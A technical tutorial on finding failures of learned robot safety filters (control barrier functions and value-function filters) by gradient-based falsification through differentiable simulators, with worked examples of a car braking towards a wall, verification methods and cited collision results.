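# Finding failures of learned safety filters with gradients from differentiable simulators

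## Learned safety filters and how they fail

A safety filter is software that sits between a robot's controller and its motors. Many times a second, the controller proposes an action, and the filter passes it on, adjusts it or replaces it to keep the robot out of states its designers have ruled out, such as a collision, a fall or a car leaving the road. A learned safety filter uses a trained model, usually a neural network, to determine what counts as safe. The model can be wrong in situations nobody has tested, and engineers want to find these errors in simulation before they run the filter on a real robot. One way is to write the controller, the filter and the physics as a single program whose derivatives a computer can calculate. The search then uses the derivatives to adjust a harmless run's starting conditions and disturbances towards ones that end in a crash.

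A safety filter lets the designer of the controller, or nominal policy, concentrate on the task. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, show that an ideal filter reduces task performance only as much as safety requires. It would override an action only when that action takes the robot out of the set of all states from which some strategy can avoid failure forever. This set excludes some states in which the robot has not yet failed, such as when a drone is flying at an obstacle too fast to turn away. The time and memory needed to compute the set exactly grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six. Many robots have more than that, so people train neural networks to approximate the set.

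### What the filter does at each step

Many filters rest on a barrier function $h$, a function of the robot's state $x$ that should be non-negative only where the robot can stay safe. The states where the learned $h$ is non-negative make up the filter's claimed safe set, whether or not they are truly safe. Suppose the state changes as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action and $U$ is the set of actions that the actuators can deliver. The barrier condition is then that, at every state in the claimed safe set,

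$$\max_{u \in U} \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x)$$

for some constant $\alpha > 0$. The left side is the best rate of change of $h$ that any allowed action can achieve. (The general theory permits other increasing functions of $h$ in place of $\alpha h$.) Far inside the set $h$ is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge the permitted rate of fall shrinks to nothing, so a robot that always takes an action satisfying the inequality never crosses.

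The filter picks, among those actions, the one closest to the nominal action $u_{\text{nom}}$:

$$u^*(x) = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{\text{nom}}(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha h(x).$$

If the nominal action already satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. The cost is quadratic in $u$ and the constraint is linear, so with linear actuator limits this is a quadratic program (QP), which computers solve quickly. *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023) gives a speed of around a thousand solutions a second, fast enough to solve a new QP at every control step.

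The other common design leaves the nominal action alone until a learned value function falls below zero, and then switches to a backup controller. The value $V(x)$ is the closest the robot will come to failure from state $x$, counted as negative if it does fail, when the controller does its best and the disturbances do their worst. In the version that Hsu and colleagues describe, the filter checks where the proposed action would lead. Writing $F$ for one step of the dynamics and $d$ for the disturbance, the executed action is

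$$u = \begin{cases} u_{\text{nom}}(x) & \text{if } \min_d V\big(F(x, u_{\text{nom}}(x), d)\big) \ge 0, \\ u_{\text{backup}}(x) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

and the backup controller takes the action that leaves $V$ highest. Some implementations look only at the sign of $V$ at the current state. Switching can make a robot jitter near the edge of the set, as the nominal policy pushes outward and the backup pushes back. The two designs are close relatives, though: where the exact $V$ is continuously differentiable, it is itself a valid barrier function, and one can put it into the QP.

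### Where a learned filter goes wrong

The barrier condition guarantees safety only under four assumptions, any of which can fail: $h$ is correct, the actuators are strong enough, the model of the robot's motion is accurate, and the filter reacts without delay.

Training can make $h$ wrong in fairly systematic ways. In *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, Serlin and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual training method needs a set of safe states as input, and that nobody has a good way to supply it. If the set is too large, no function can satisfy every term of the training loss, and the network's claimed safe set ends up including states from which failure is unavoidable. They stress that the result carries no guarantee unless it is verified separately. Learned value functions have the same weakness. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) use one to keep a humanoid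 robot clear of a person, but call it a practical estimate rather than a certificate, because approximation error and a discount factor used in training can both move it away from the true value.

In some states, no allowed action meets the condition. With unlimited force, almost any candidate for $h$ would pass, and So and colleagues note that many papers ignore actuator limits. Their example is a point mass with capped acceleration that must not cross a line. A natural candidate lets the mass approach at a speed proportional to its distance from the line. But stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the candidate always allows some states where it is too late to stop, unless the constant is zero, which forbids any approach. When no action satisfies the constraint, the QP has no solution and designers need an extra rule, such as making a car brake as hard as possible. Other filters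 include a slack variable, which lets the solver break the condition for a penalty. The filter in *FAITH* moves towards the action with the lowest predicted peak harm. Under a strong push, the humanoid gives up its balance and falls away from the person.

The model may also omit a disturbance. The QP takes $f$ and $g$ from a model, and Castañeda and colleagues state that solving it requires perfect knowledge of the state and the dynamics. The effect of model error varies a lot. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a test of a learned-barrier filter at 4 m/s on 16 obstacle layouts, with friction lowered to 70% of its value in the training data. The planner alone was unsafe on 7 layouts and the filtered system on 1. This is encouraging for the filter, but the sample is small (p = 0.07 for the difference), and held-out layouts are not worst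 cases.

Slow updates can make a safety filter fail whether or not it was learned. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the barrier condition assumes the filter computes and applies its action continuously. A real filter computes an action and holds it until the next step. If it updates every tenth of a second, a car at 10 m/s travels a metre between updates. In the simulations of *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a barrier-function filter violated its safety requirement at the slower update rates. Stale state estimates and missed deadlines cause similar failures, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh estimates and timely computation among the requirements for a working filter.

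### Collision rates with learned filters

*ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tests how often these errors end in a collision by running several learned value functions as switch-type filters in a simulated encounter between two aircraft. One aircraft flies straight ahead unless the filter intervenes, while the other tries to hit it, and both have limited turn rates. The problem is small enough for a conventional grid solver to compute the true value function, so every run could start from a state where a correct filter avoids the collision.

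The comparison covered three training methods and one combination. DeepReach trains a network on the equation that the true value function satisfies. MADR adds training labels from simulated runs in which an optimiser chose the controls. ConDR changes the loss so that errors fall on the cautious side. The pursuer either turned towards its target as fast as possible or followed a strategy taken from a learned value function. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision, with 400 starts for each of three to five training seeds. The two systems describe the same encounter, one in relative coordinates (three state variables) and the other in absolute coordinates (six).

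| Filter | 3 variables, direct pursuit | 3 variables, learned pursuit | 6 variables, direct pursuit | 6 variables, learned pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 21.5% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepReach | 4.6% | 4.0% | 3.4% | 9.8% |
| MADR | 9.0% | 17.2% | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| ConDR with MADR | 7.7% | 15.3% | 4.3% | 11.8% |
| ConDR | 0.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% | 7.8% |

Every start was safe in principle, so each collision in the filtered rows is a failure of the filter. The worst result is MADR's against the learned pursuer, where it removed only a fifth of the collisions. ConDR did best, but 7.8% of its runs in the last column still ended in a collision. The comparison comes from ConDR's developers, so the ranking deserves some caution, but the conclusion that learned filters fail at appreciable rates doesn't depend on it.

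The classification errors behind these numbers look much smaller. In the three-variable system, DeepReach labelled only 0.22% of the unsafe states as safe, yet 4.6% of its runs against the direct pursuer ended in a collision. This is probably because the nominal policy and the pursuer together drive the system to the edge of the claimed safe set, where the errors are. The backup controller also steers by the gradient of $V$, which can be wrong even where the sign of $V$ is right. Either way, testing $h$ or $V$ on randomly sampled states gives rather little information about how the filter behaves in a rollout (one simulated run of policy, filter and dynamics together).

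Givens and colleagues also tested two larger systems, three cooperating vehicles with nine state variables and a quadrotor with thirteen. No grid solver can handle systems this large, so they couldn't rule out starts from which a collision was unavoidable. The vehicles collided in 12.6% of runs with DeepReach and 4.2% with ConDR from the same starts, so at least two thirds of the collisions with DeepReach were avoidable. On the quadrotor, DeepReach was barely better than no filter (8.1% against 8.5%).

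### A car and a wall

A much smaller system shows how such an error can hide. A car at distance $d$ from a wall drives towards it at speed $v$, so that $d' = -v$ and $v' = u + w$. Here $u$ is the commanded acceleration and $w$ is a disturbance such as a slope. The brakes can deliver at most 2 m/s². At full braking the car needs $v^2/(2 \cdot 2) = 0.25v^2$ metres to stop, so the right barrier function is $d - 0.25v^2$. Suppose that training has instead produced

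$$h = d - 0.20v^2,$$

which would be right for a car that brakes at 2.5 m/s². The nominal policy holds its speed. The filter requires $h' \ge -\alpha h$ and brakes fully when no action can achieve that.

With $w = 0$, differentiating gives $h' = -v - 0.4vu$. Full braking, $u = -2$, makes this as large as it can be, namely $-0.2v$. The filter can therefore meet its condition only while $\alpha h \ge 0.2v$. Once $\alpha h$ falls below $0.2v$ the brakes saturate: the condition calls for more than 2 m/s² and the car gets 2 m/s². (With the correct coefficient, full braking gives $h' = 0$, and the condition can be met everywhere in the safe set.)

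Let $v_s$ be the speed at the moment of saturation. At that moment $h = 0.2v_s/\alpha$, so the distance to the wall is $0.2v_s/\alpha + 0.20v_s^2$, while the car needs $0.25v_s^2$ to stop. It runs out of room when

$$0.25v_s^2 > \frac{0.2v_s}{\alpha} + 0.20v_s^2, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad v_s > \frac{4}{\alpha}.$$

The argument so far doesn't account for the possibility that the filter might ease off the brakes before the car stops. Under full braking, $\alpha h$ climbs back to $0.2v$ when the speed has dropped to $4/\alpha - v_s$. For $v_s > 4/\alpha$ that speed is negative, so the brakes stay fully on until the car hits the wall. For a slower car, the condition can be met again while $h$ is still positive, and the filter keeps $h$ positive from then on. If $v_s$ is below $2/\alpha$, the condition can always be met. The car therefore crashes exactly when $v_s$ exceeds $4/\alpha$.

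With $\alpha = 1$ per second, a car whose brakes saturate at 10 m/s has 22 metres left but needs 25 to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s. If the brakes saturate at 3 m/s, the car has 2.4 metres left and needs 2.25, so it stops in time. The filter has already slowed the car somewhat by the time the brakes saturate, and numerical integration gives about 6.9 m/s as the lowest cruising speed that leads to a crash. Tests that start the car well back from the wall and never exceed that speed will show no crashes, however many runs they include.

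The tester could also start the car in the strip where $0.20v^2 \le d < 0.25v^2$, which belongs to the claimed safe set although no braking can stop the car in time. That would expose the error at any speed. The example instead starts each run where the filter can still meet its condition. A disturbance such as a downhill slope with $w = 0.4$ m/s² raises the true stopping distance to about $0.31v^2$, so even the barrier function with the correct coefficient of 0.25 overestimates the safe set.

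### Falsification and differentiation

Searching for the fast start that makes the car crash is a form of falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines falsification as finding a sequence of disturbances that makes a system violate a stated requirement. Here the search can also vary the starting state. Verification means proving that a system meets its requirements. Finding a single crash falsifies the car's filter, but a search that finds none can only raise confidence in the filter, not verify it.

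Black-box search is falsification that uses only the outcomes of rollouts. It runs the system from a chosen starting state with chosen disturbances, observes how close the car came to the wall, and uses the result to choose the next attempt. It applies to almost any system, and Corso and colleagues say it is often the only feasible option for large ones because proof methods scale poorly. They mention gradient-based optimisation only briefly, as a possibility if the black-box assumption is relaxed.

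A differentiable simulator returns the result of a run along with the derivatives of that result with respect to the inputs, for example how many centimetres closer to the wall the car would have come for each extra metre per second of starting speed. The usual way to get these derivatives is reverse-mode differentiation, in which the computer records the operations of the run and then works backwards through them with the chain rule, from the final number to every input. One backward pass yields all the derivatives of that number and takes as much computation as a few forward runs, however many inputs there are. A 500-step run of the car has 502 inputs (a starting distance, a starting speed and a value of $w$ at each step), so estimating the same derivatives by changing one input at a time would take 502 further simulations.

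## What the search minimises

The backward pass starts from a single number, the margin, which is the smallest distance to violation over a rollout. Let $x_0$ be the starting state, $w = (w_0, \dots, w_{T-1})$ the disturbance sequence and $\ell(x)$ the distance to violation in state $x$, which turns negative after a violation. For the car, $\ell$ is simply the distance to the wall. Each step of the simulation computes $x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u^*(x_t), w_t)$, where $u^*$ is the filtered action, and the search tries to solve

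$$\min_{x_0,\, w} \; \min_{1 \le t \le T} \ell(x_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_0) \ge 0, \quad x_0 \in X_0, \quad |w_t| \le w_{\max}.$$

Here $X_0$ is the set of starting states the robot could plausibly meet in use. If the search reaches a negative value, it has found a failure.

Without these restrictions the search returns trivial failures. For example, it could start the car one metre from the wall at 10 m/s. No filter could prevent that crash, so it would not be evidence of a flaw in the one being tested. Requiring $h(x_0) \ge 0$ keeps the start inside the claimed safe set. Disturbances need a limit for a similar reason. A downhill slope with $w = 2$ m/s² cancels the car's brakes, so a search allowed to use it can crash the car under any barrier function. The sensible value for $w_{\max}$ is the largest disturbance the designers expect the filter to handle. The set $X_0$ excludes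 states such as speeds the motor can't reach. If the horizon $T$ is too short, the run can end while the car is still rolling and miss the crash.

A search that can start in the strip where the car is already too close to stop can easily find crashes, but these crashes are much alike. To find failures that develop during a run, the tester can also require $\alpha h \ge 0.2v$ at the start, so that the filter can initially meet its condition. A tester who cares most about likely failures can add the probability of the disturbances to the objective.

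The limit on disturbances is easy to enforce by clipping every $w_t$ to its allowed range after each gradient step. The starting state is harder to constrain because $h$ is a neural network and no formula gives the nearest state with $h \ge 0$. The search can penalise negative $h(x_0)$ or shorten any step that would leave the learned safe set. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* that ordinary gradient search makes poor progress along the edge of such a set. Their method turns the search direction towards the tangent of the edge, which allows larger steps that stay inside.

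### Smoothing the minimum over time

Because the margin is a minimum over time, its gradient comes only from the step with the smallest distance. Suppose a drone passes one obstacle at step 30 with 0.50 m to spare and another at step 80 with 0.52 m. The margin is 0.50 m, and its derivative is 1 with respect to the distance at step 30 and 0 with respect to the distance at every other step. The backward pass propagates this derivative from step 30 to earlier steps, so disturbances after step 30 receive no gradient. The search therefore tries to reduce the distance to the first obstacle, even if the second would be much easier to hit. If an update makes the second pass closer than the first, the gradient jumps to step 80.

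The usual remedy is to replace the minimum with a log-sum-exp:

$$m_s = -\frac{1}{s} \ln \sum_{t=1}^{T} e^{-s\,\ell(x_t)}.$$

The parameter $s$ sets the sharpness. If the true margin is $m$, the largest term in the sum is $e^{-sm}$, so the whole sum lies between $e^{-sm}$ and $T e^{-sm}$. Taking logarithms gives

$$m - \frac{\ln T}{s} \le m_s \le m,$$

which is the bound that *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026) uses for smoothed minima in trajectory planning. With $T = 100$ and $s = 2$ per metre, the error can reach 2.3 m. The derivative of $m_s$ with respect to the distance at step $t$ is $e^{-s\ell(x_t)}$ divided by the sum. These weights are all positive and add up to one, so every step gets some of the gradient and the closest steps get most per step.

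The following table shows the effect of $s$ on a 100-step run in which the robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle at one step and 2.5 m away at the other 99.

| Sharpness $s$ (per metre) | Error bound | Smoothed margin | Share of gradient at the closest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2 m | −6.7 m | 2.7% |
| 2 | 2.3 m | −0.02 m | 36% |
| 10 | 0.46 m | 0.50 m | over 99.99% |

At $s = 0.5$ the search mostly lowers the average distance, so it can shift the whole path towards the obstacle while barely changing the near miss. At $s = 10$ nearly all the gradient goes to the closest step, but the drone's two near misses would still share it, 55% to 45%. At $s = 1000$ they would no longer share it, and the problems of using the exact minimum come back. *STLCG++* (2025) describes a common compromise from deep learning of starting with a soft function and sharpening it as the optimisation proceeds.

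The smoothed margin is never higher than the true one. This is useful in planning, because a positive smoothed margin guarantees a safe run, but in falsification it produces false alarms. At $s = 2$, the run in the table has a smoothed margin of −0.02 m, although the robot never comes closer than half a metre. The search should therefore follow the gradient of the smoothed margin but check each candidate against the exact minimum.

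*STLCG++* also lists an alternative, the average of the distances under the same weights. A weighted average can't fall below the minimum, so here a negative value does prove a failure. But its gradient gives a negative weight to any step whose distance is more than $1/s$ above the average, so lowering the average pushes the robot away from the obstacle at those steps.

Long runs dilute the gradient further. If the run in the table had 1,000 steps, with 999 of them at 2.5 m, the closest step's share at $s = 2$ would drop from 36% to 5%. Raising $s$ in proportion to $\ln T$ keeps the error bound fixed, but as *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* points out, the share still tends to zero if the other steps lie within that error of the closest. *SparseMax-dSTL* (2026) proposes a different smooth function, whose weights come from a projection called sparsemax. Steps well above the minimum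 get a weight of exactly zero, and the weight on violating steps has a lower bound that doesn't depend on run length. This paper is also about trajectory planning, and it's an open question whether its method helps find failures of a safety filter.

### Requirements beyond "never collide"

Many requirements involve timing, such as slowing down soon after entering a certain zone. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for stating such requirements precisely. It assigns each run a number, the robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it. The rules below follow the definition in *LogiC-Diff* (2026), with the standard rule for "or" added. In these rules, $\rho_A(t)$ is the robustness of requirement $A$ at time $t$.

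| Requirement | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $f(x) \ge c$ | $f(x_t) - c$ |
| not $A$ | $-\rho_A(t)$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | $\min\{\rho_A(t), \rho_B(t)\}$ |
| $A$ or $B$ | $\max\{\rho_A(t), \rho_B(t)\}$ |
| always $A$, from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead | $\min$ of $\rho_A(t')$ over $t'$ from $t+a$ to $t+b$ |
| eventually $A$, from $a$ to $b$ seconds ahead | $\max$ of $\rho_A(t')$ over the same times |

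There is also an "until" operator, which combines a maximum with two minima. The robustness of "always $\ell(x) \ge 0$" is the margin, so the search problem above is the simplest case.

Now take the requirement that whenever the car is within 5 m of a crossing, its speed must drop to 2 m/s or less within a second. In STL this is "always ($d \ge 5$, or eventually within one second $v \le 2$)", and its robustness is

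$$\rho = \min_t \max\Big\{ d_t - 5, \; \max_{t \le t' \le t+1} (2 - v_{t'}) \Big\}.$$

If the car is 4 m away at some moment and its lowest speed over the next second is 2.6 m/s, the two terms are −1 and −0.6. The larger is −0.6, so the run violates the requirement and, if this is the worst moment, the gradient comes from the speed term. But this compares metres with metres per second. With speeds in km/h, the speed term would be about −2.2, so the distance term would be larger and the gradient would come from that instead. The choice of units doesn't change the sign of the robustness, but it can change the search direction, so the tester should scale each term sensibly.

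*GradSTL* (2025) handles nested formulas with a recursive algorithm that smooths each minimum and maximum and returns the derivative with respect to any state variable at any time. With log-sum-exp, each level of nesting adds its own error. If the crossing requirement covers 500 steps at 50 steps per second, then at $s = 10$ the outer minimum can make the smoothed value up to 0.62 too low, or the inner maximum can make it up to 0.39 too high. Its sign can therefore be wrong, so here too the exact formula has to confirm each failure. Some alternatives redefine robustness to be smooth from the start. *Differentiable Ternary Temporal Logic Semantics with Polynomial Surrogate Networks* (2026) mentions versions based on averages and on accumulation over time.

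### Searching one state at a time

Simulating and differentiating a whole rollout for each gradient step is expensive. A cheaper search looks for single states where the barrier condition fails. Define the residual

$$r(x) = \max_{u \in U} \nabla h(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha h(x).$$

The condition holds at $x$ when $r(x) \ge 0$, so a counterexample is a state with $h(x) \ge 0$ and $r(x) < 0$. Evaluating $r$ needs no simulation. It also needs no QP if each actuator has its own limits, because the best action then puts every actuator at one end of its range.

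The standard method is projected gradient descent: take a step that lowers $r$, move the state back into the allowed region if it has left, and repeat. For the car with $h = d - 0.20v^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, the residual is

$$r = d - 0.2v^2 - 0.2v.$$

$r$ falls as the distance shrinks and as the speed rises. Suppose the search starts at 30 m and 8 m/s, where $r = 15.6$, and each step reduces the distance by 0.5 m and raises the speed by 0.5 m/s. After six steps the state is 27 m and 11 m/s, with $r = 0.6$. The seventh step, which uses the seventh gradient evaluation, reaches a counterexample at 26.5 m and 11.5 m/s, where $h = 0.05$ and $r = -2.25$.

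Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, use such a search inside a training loop. They train a controller together with a Lyapunov function rather than a barrier function. A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere and falls along every run, which proves that the system settles at the target. The conditions differ from the barrier condition, but they too must hold at every state in a region, so the loop carries over. It runs as follows:

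1. Train both networks on 15,000 states drawn at random from the region.
2. Freeze the networks and choose new states to start the search. In the example that sets the pattern, 70% come from across the region and 30% from around the edge of a small ball at the target, where the later formal check struggles most.
3. For each state, compute the gradient of the training loss, move every coordinate by 0.04 in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the result to the region. Do this 60 times. The coordinates run from −1 to 1, so 60 steps are enough to carry a state right across.
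4. Add every state that breaks a condition along the way to the training set, and train again.
5. Once the search finds nothing more, run dReal, a solver that can prove inequalities over whole regions. If dReal finds a violation, add states from around it to the training set and go back to training.

A separate calculation covers the ball around the target. Hu and colleagues report that dReal certified all three of their examples: a chaotic system and a magnetically levitated ball, each with three state variables, and a pendulum with two.

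Hu and colleagues describe two further searches. One uses a generative network trained to turn random noise into candidate states that raise the loss. The other is a particle swarm, in which many candidate states move through the region, each heading partly towards the best point it has visited and partly towards the best point any of them has visited. They include the swarm because it uses no gradients, and gradients can vanish. The levitation controller ends in a tanh function that keeps the voltage within limits, and tanh is almost flat when its input is large, so for that example they ran a swarm of 1,000 particles alongside the gradient search.

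The loss is also flat wherever a state satisfies the conditions with some slack, because its terms have the form $\max(0, \text{violation})$ and are zero there, as are their gradients. A gradient search on this loss can't move such a state, so it can only increase existing violations. The search can avoid this by following the unclipped residual, as in the car example, or by using a softplus, a smooth version of $\max(0, \cdot)$ with a positive slope everywhere.

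It's hard to tell how much the extra searches help. None of the three examples uses the generative network, only one uses the swarm, and the paper doesn't compare the searches. It gives good reasons to expect vanishing gradients, but doesn't measure how many counterexamples a gradient search misses because of them.

Retraining on counterexamples can also shrink the claimed safe set, because the easiest way for a network to satisfy the condition at more states is to classify fewer states as safe. Yang and colleagues saw the set disappear in some cases. They therefore use a training loss that favours including states that satisfy the safety constraint and from which the system enters the claimed set in one step. These states are also safe, provided the set itself is valid. With this loss and the improved search along the edge, they report verified value functions on all nine of their benchmark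 tasks.

### Checking every state

Yang and colleagues run the gradient search before formal verification because a freshly trained network usually has many counterexamples, and the search returns a batch of them while each run of their verifier returns only one. But counterexamples become very sparse when there are many state variables, so a search can easily miss the ones that remain.

A verifier has to cover every state. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the state space into simplices (triangles when there are two state variables). Within each simplex, the method encloses every activation function of the network between two straight lines and passes these bounds through the layers to get linear lower and upper bounds on $h$. It also bounds the gradient of $h$ and the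 dynamics in a similar way, then combines these bounds into linear bounds on the residual $r$.

Linear bounds are easy to check. If the lower bound on $r$ is non-negative throughout a simplex, the barrier condition holds there. If the upper bound on $r$ is negative and the lower bound on $h$ is non-negative at some state, that state is a counterexample. When the bounds are too loose to decide, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again on each half. The simplices become small where $h$ or $r$ is close to zero and can stay large elsewhere.

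Vertovec and colleagues tested six networks on a desktop computer with an older graphics card. dReal finished two of them in 635 and 1,820 seconds, while their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds on the same networks. On two others, dReal ran out of time, while bound propagation took 25 and 145 seconds. The slowest network needed about 36 minutes and 3 million simplices. All six networks passed, so the results don't show how quickly the method finds a counterexample in a faulty network.

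Several other approaches aim for exact answers or try to avoid the find-and-retrain loop:

- ReLU networks, whose kinks also spoil the filter's gradient, consist of linear pieces that a verifier can check one by one. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, train the network to have fewer pieces along the edge of the claimed safe set, and add any counterexample from the verifier to the training data. These include states where the condition fails and states that $h$ labels safe although they already violate the requirement.
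- In 2026, Ren, Xue and colleagues, in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, gave a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For a system with its controller already built in, they check only the states where $h = 0$, and the motion there must not point out of the set. They note that methods based on merely sufficient conditions can reject valid barriers.
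- *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains on enclosures of whole sets of states instead of samples. Once the loss reaches zero, the barrier is valid and needs no further check.
- *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) looks for a smaller region on which the learned function does work. In one example this took 8.76 seconds.

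The computation needed for verification still typically grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Yang and colleagues needed more than two hours to verify a fairly small network for a system with four. A quadrotor with thirteen state variables is probably far too large for these methods, but a gradient search on it is feasible. For small systems, it makes sense to search first and verify afterwards, but search may be the only option for large ones.

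### Broken conditions and crashes

Even a perfect search for broken conditions doesn't show whether the robot will crash. At 3 m/s and 2.35 m from the wall, the earlier car with $h = d - 0.20v^2$ and $\alpha = 1$ has $h = 0.55$ and $r = -0.05$. The condition fails because it requires braking at about 2.04 m/s² and the car can manage only 2. But the car needs only 2.25 m to stop at full braking. The filter brakes fully until the speed has dropped to about 0.6 m/s, when it can meet its condition again, and the car never touches the wall.

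The barrier condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so a robot that briefly lets $h$ fall too fast may still have room to recover. The violation also depends partly on the choice of $\alpha$, since the same state would satisfy the condition with $\alpha = 2$. At the edge, where $h = 0$, the condition doesn't depend on $\alpha$. There $r = -0.2v$, which is negative at every speed above zero, and these states do lead to a crash. A counterexample may also be a state the robot never reaches. The one that the gradient search found, at 11.5 m/s, is irrelevant to a car that can't exceed 5 m/s.

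Crashes can also happen when the condition holds everywhere. With the correct function for a level road, $h = d - 0.25v^2$, the filter can always meet its condition when $w = 0$, so a single-state search will find nothing and a verifier will approve the function. But the car might start on a downhill slope with $w = 0.4$ m/s², at 10 m/s and 26 m from the wall. The filter's model gives a stopping distance of 25 m, so $h = 1$ at the start. On the slope, the car can slow down at only 1.6 m/s² and needs 31.25 m to stop. Even if it brakes fully from the start, it hits the wall at about 4 m/s.

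A rollout search finds this crash because it can choose $w$. A single-state search can find it too if the residual includes the worst allowed disturbance. With $w = 0.4$ the residual becomes $r = \alpha h - 0.2v$, which equals −1 at this state when $\alpha = 1$. Hu and colleagues treat errors in a model learned from noisy data similarly, by requiring their condition to hold for every model consistent with the data. They used dReal to certify a pendulum controller under this requirement. But their allowance for noise grows with the number of samples, and in their experiments they could certify the controller only with up to 1,000 samples.

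Such worst-case conditions also flag more states from which the robot would recover. The states from a single-state search are therefore worth using as starting points for rollouts, which show whether the filter, the nominal policy and an allowed disturbance sequence together produce a crash.

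## Carrying the gradient back through a simulated run

To lower the margin, the search needs its derivatives with respect to the starting state and every disturbance. From here on, let $\pi$ be the nominal policy, $F$ the filter and $f$ one simulated step of the dynamics. The closed loop is then

$$x_{t+1} = f\big(x_t,\; F(x_t, \pi(x_t)),\; w_t\big).$$

Let $\lambda_t$ be the derivative of the smoothed margin with respect to $x_t$, counting every effect on later states. A change in $x_t$ alters the distance $\ell(x_t)$ at that step, and it also alters $x_{t+1}$, whose effect on the margin is $\lambda_{t+1}$. Adding the two gives a recursion that starts at the end of the run and works backwards:

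$$\lambda_T = p_T \nabla \ell(x_T), \qquad \lambda_t = A_t^\top \lambda_{t+1} + p_t \nabla \ell(x_t).$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the gradient that the smoothed minimum gives to step $t$. (The margin doesn't count the starting state, so $p_0 = 0$.) The matrix $A_t$ describes how a small change in $x_t$ carries over to $x_{t+1}$:

$$A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial F}{\partial u_{\text{nom}}}\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

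Its three terms are three routes from one state to the next:

- through the dynamics: a faster car covers more ground in the next step, whatever its brakes do;
- through the policy: the nominal policy proposes a different action in a different state, and the filter lets some of that difference through;
- through the filter's own reading of the state: $h$ and its gradient depend on $x$, so the filter corrects the same proposal differently in a different state.

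At the end of the backward pass, $\lambda_0$ is the gradient with respect to the starting state. The gradient with respect to each disturbance is $(\partial f/\partial w)^\top \lambda_{t+1}$.

It is easy to leave out the route through the filter's reading by accident. For example, when the car with $h = d - 0.20v^2$ and $\alpha = 1$ is 3.8 m from the wall and moving at 3 m/s, the filter brakes at 0.83 m/s². It would brake about 1.56 m/s² harder for each extra metre per second of speed, so an extra 1 m/s shrinks to about 0.84 m/s over a step of 0.1 s. A program that ignored this route would carry the full 1 m/s forward, and so overestimate how much of any extra starting speed remains when the car reaches the wall.

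The whole search then looks like this:

```
choose x[0] in X0 with h(x[0]) >= 0, and allowed disturbances w[0..T-1]
repeat until the budget runs out:
    # forward pass
    for t = 0 to T-1:
        u[t]   = F(x[t], pi(x[t]))
        x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t], w[t])
    if min over t >= 1 of l(x[t]) < 0:
        return x[0], w                      # a failure
    # backward pass
    p   = weights of the smoothed minimum   # with p[0] = 0
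    lam = p[T] * grad l(x[T])
    for t = T-1 down to 0:
        g[t] = (df/dw)^T lam
        lam  = A[t]^T lam + p[t] * grad l(x[t])
    # update
    w[t] = clip(w[t] - step_w * g[t], -w_max, w_max)  for every t
    x[0] = x[0] - step_x * lam, shortening the step
           until x[0] is in X0 and h(x[0]) >= 0
```

This is a local search, so it can settle on a run that is merely closer to failure than its neighbours. The usual response is to restart the search from other states.

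### The car under full braking

Suppose the car is 3.2 m from the wall at 4 m/s. Here $h = 3.2 - 0.20 \cdot 16 = 0$, so the car starts exactly on the edge of the claimed safe set. The filter can't meet its condition and brakes fully until the car stops. With a constant push $w$, the stopping distance is $v^2/(2(2-w))$ and the margin is

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2(2 - w)}.$$

At $w = 0$ this equals $3.2 - 4 = -0.8$. The negative value assumes a simulator that lets the car roll through the wall. A simulator that stops the car on impact has to differentiate the collision as well, which brings problems of its own. The derivatives are

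$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial d} = 1, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial v} = -\frac{v}{2 - w} = -2, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial w} = -\frac{v^2}{2(2-w)^2} = -2.$$

The backward recursion gives the same numbers without the formula. The two seconds of braking can be divided into four half-second steps. The brakes are at their limit, so small changes in the state don't change the action, and the gradient passes only through the dynamics. The distance is smallest at the end of the last step, so the backward pass starts there, with a derivative of 1 for distance and 0 for speed. Each step backwards leaves the distance derivative at 1 and lowers the speed derivative by 0.5, because an extra 1 m/s covers an extra half metre in half a second.

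| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Speed (m/s) | Derivative of margin by speed | Derivative by the push in the next half second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 4 | −2.0 | −0.875 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 3 | −1.5 | −0.625 |
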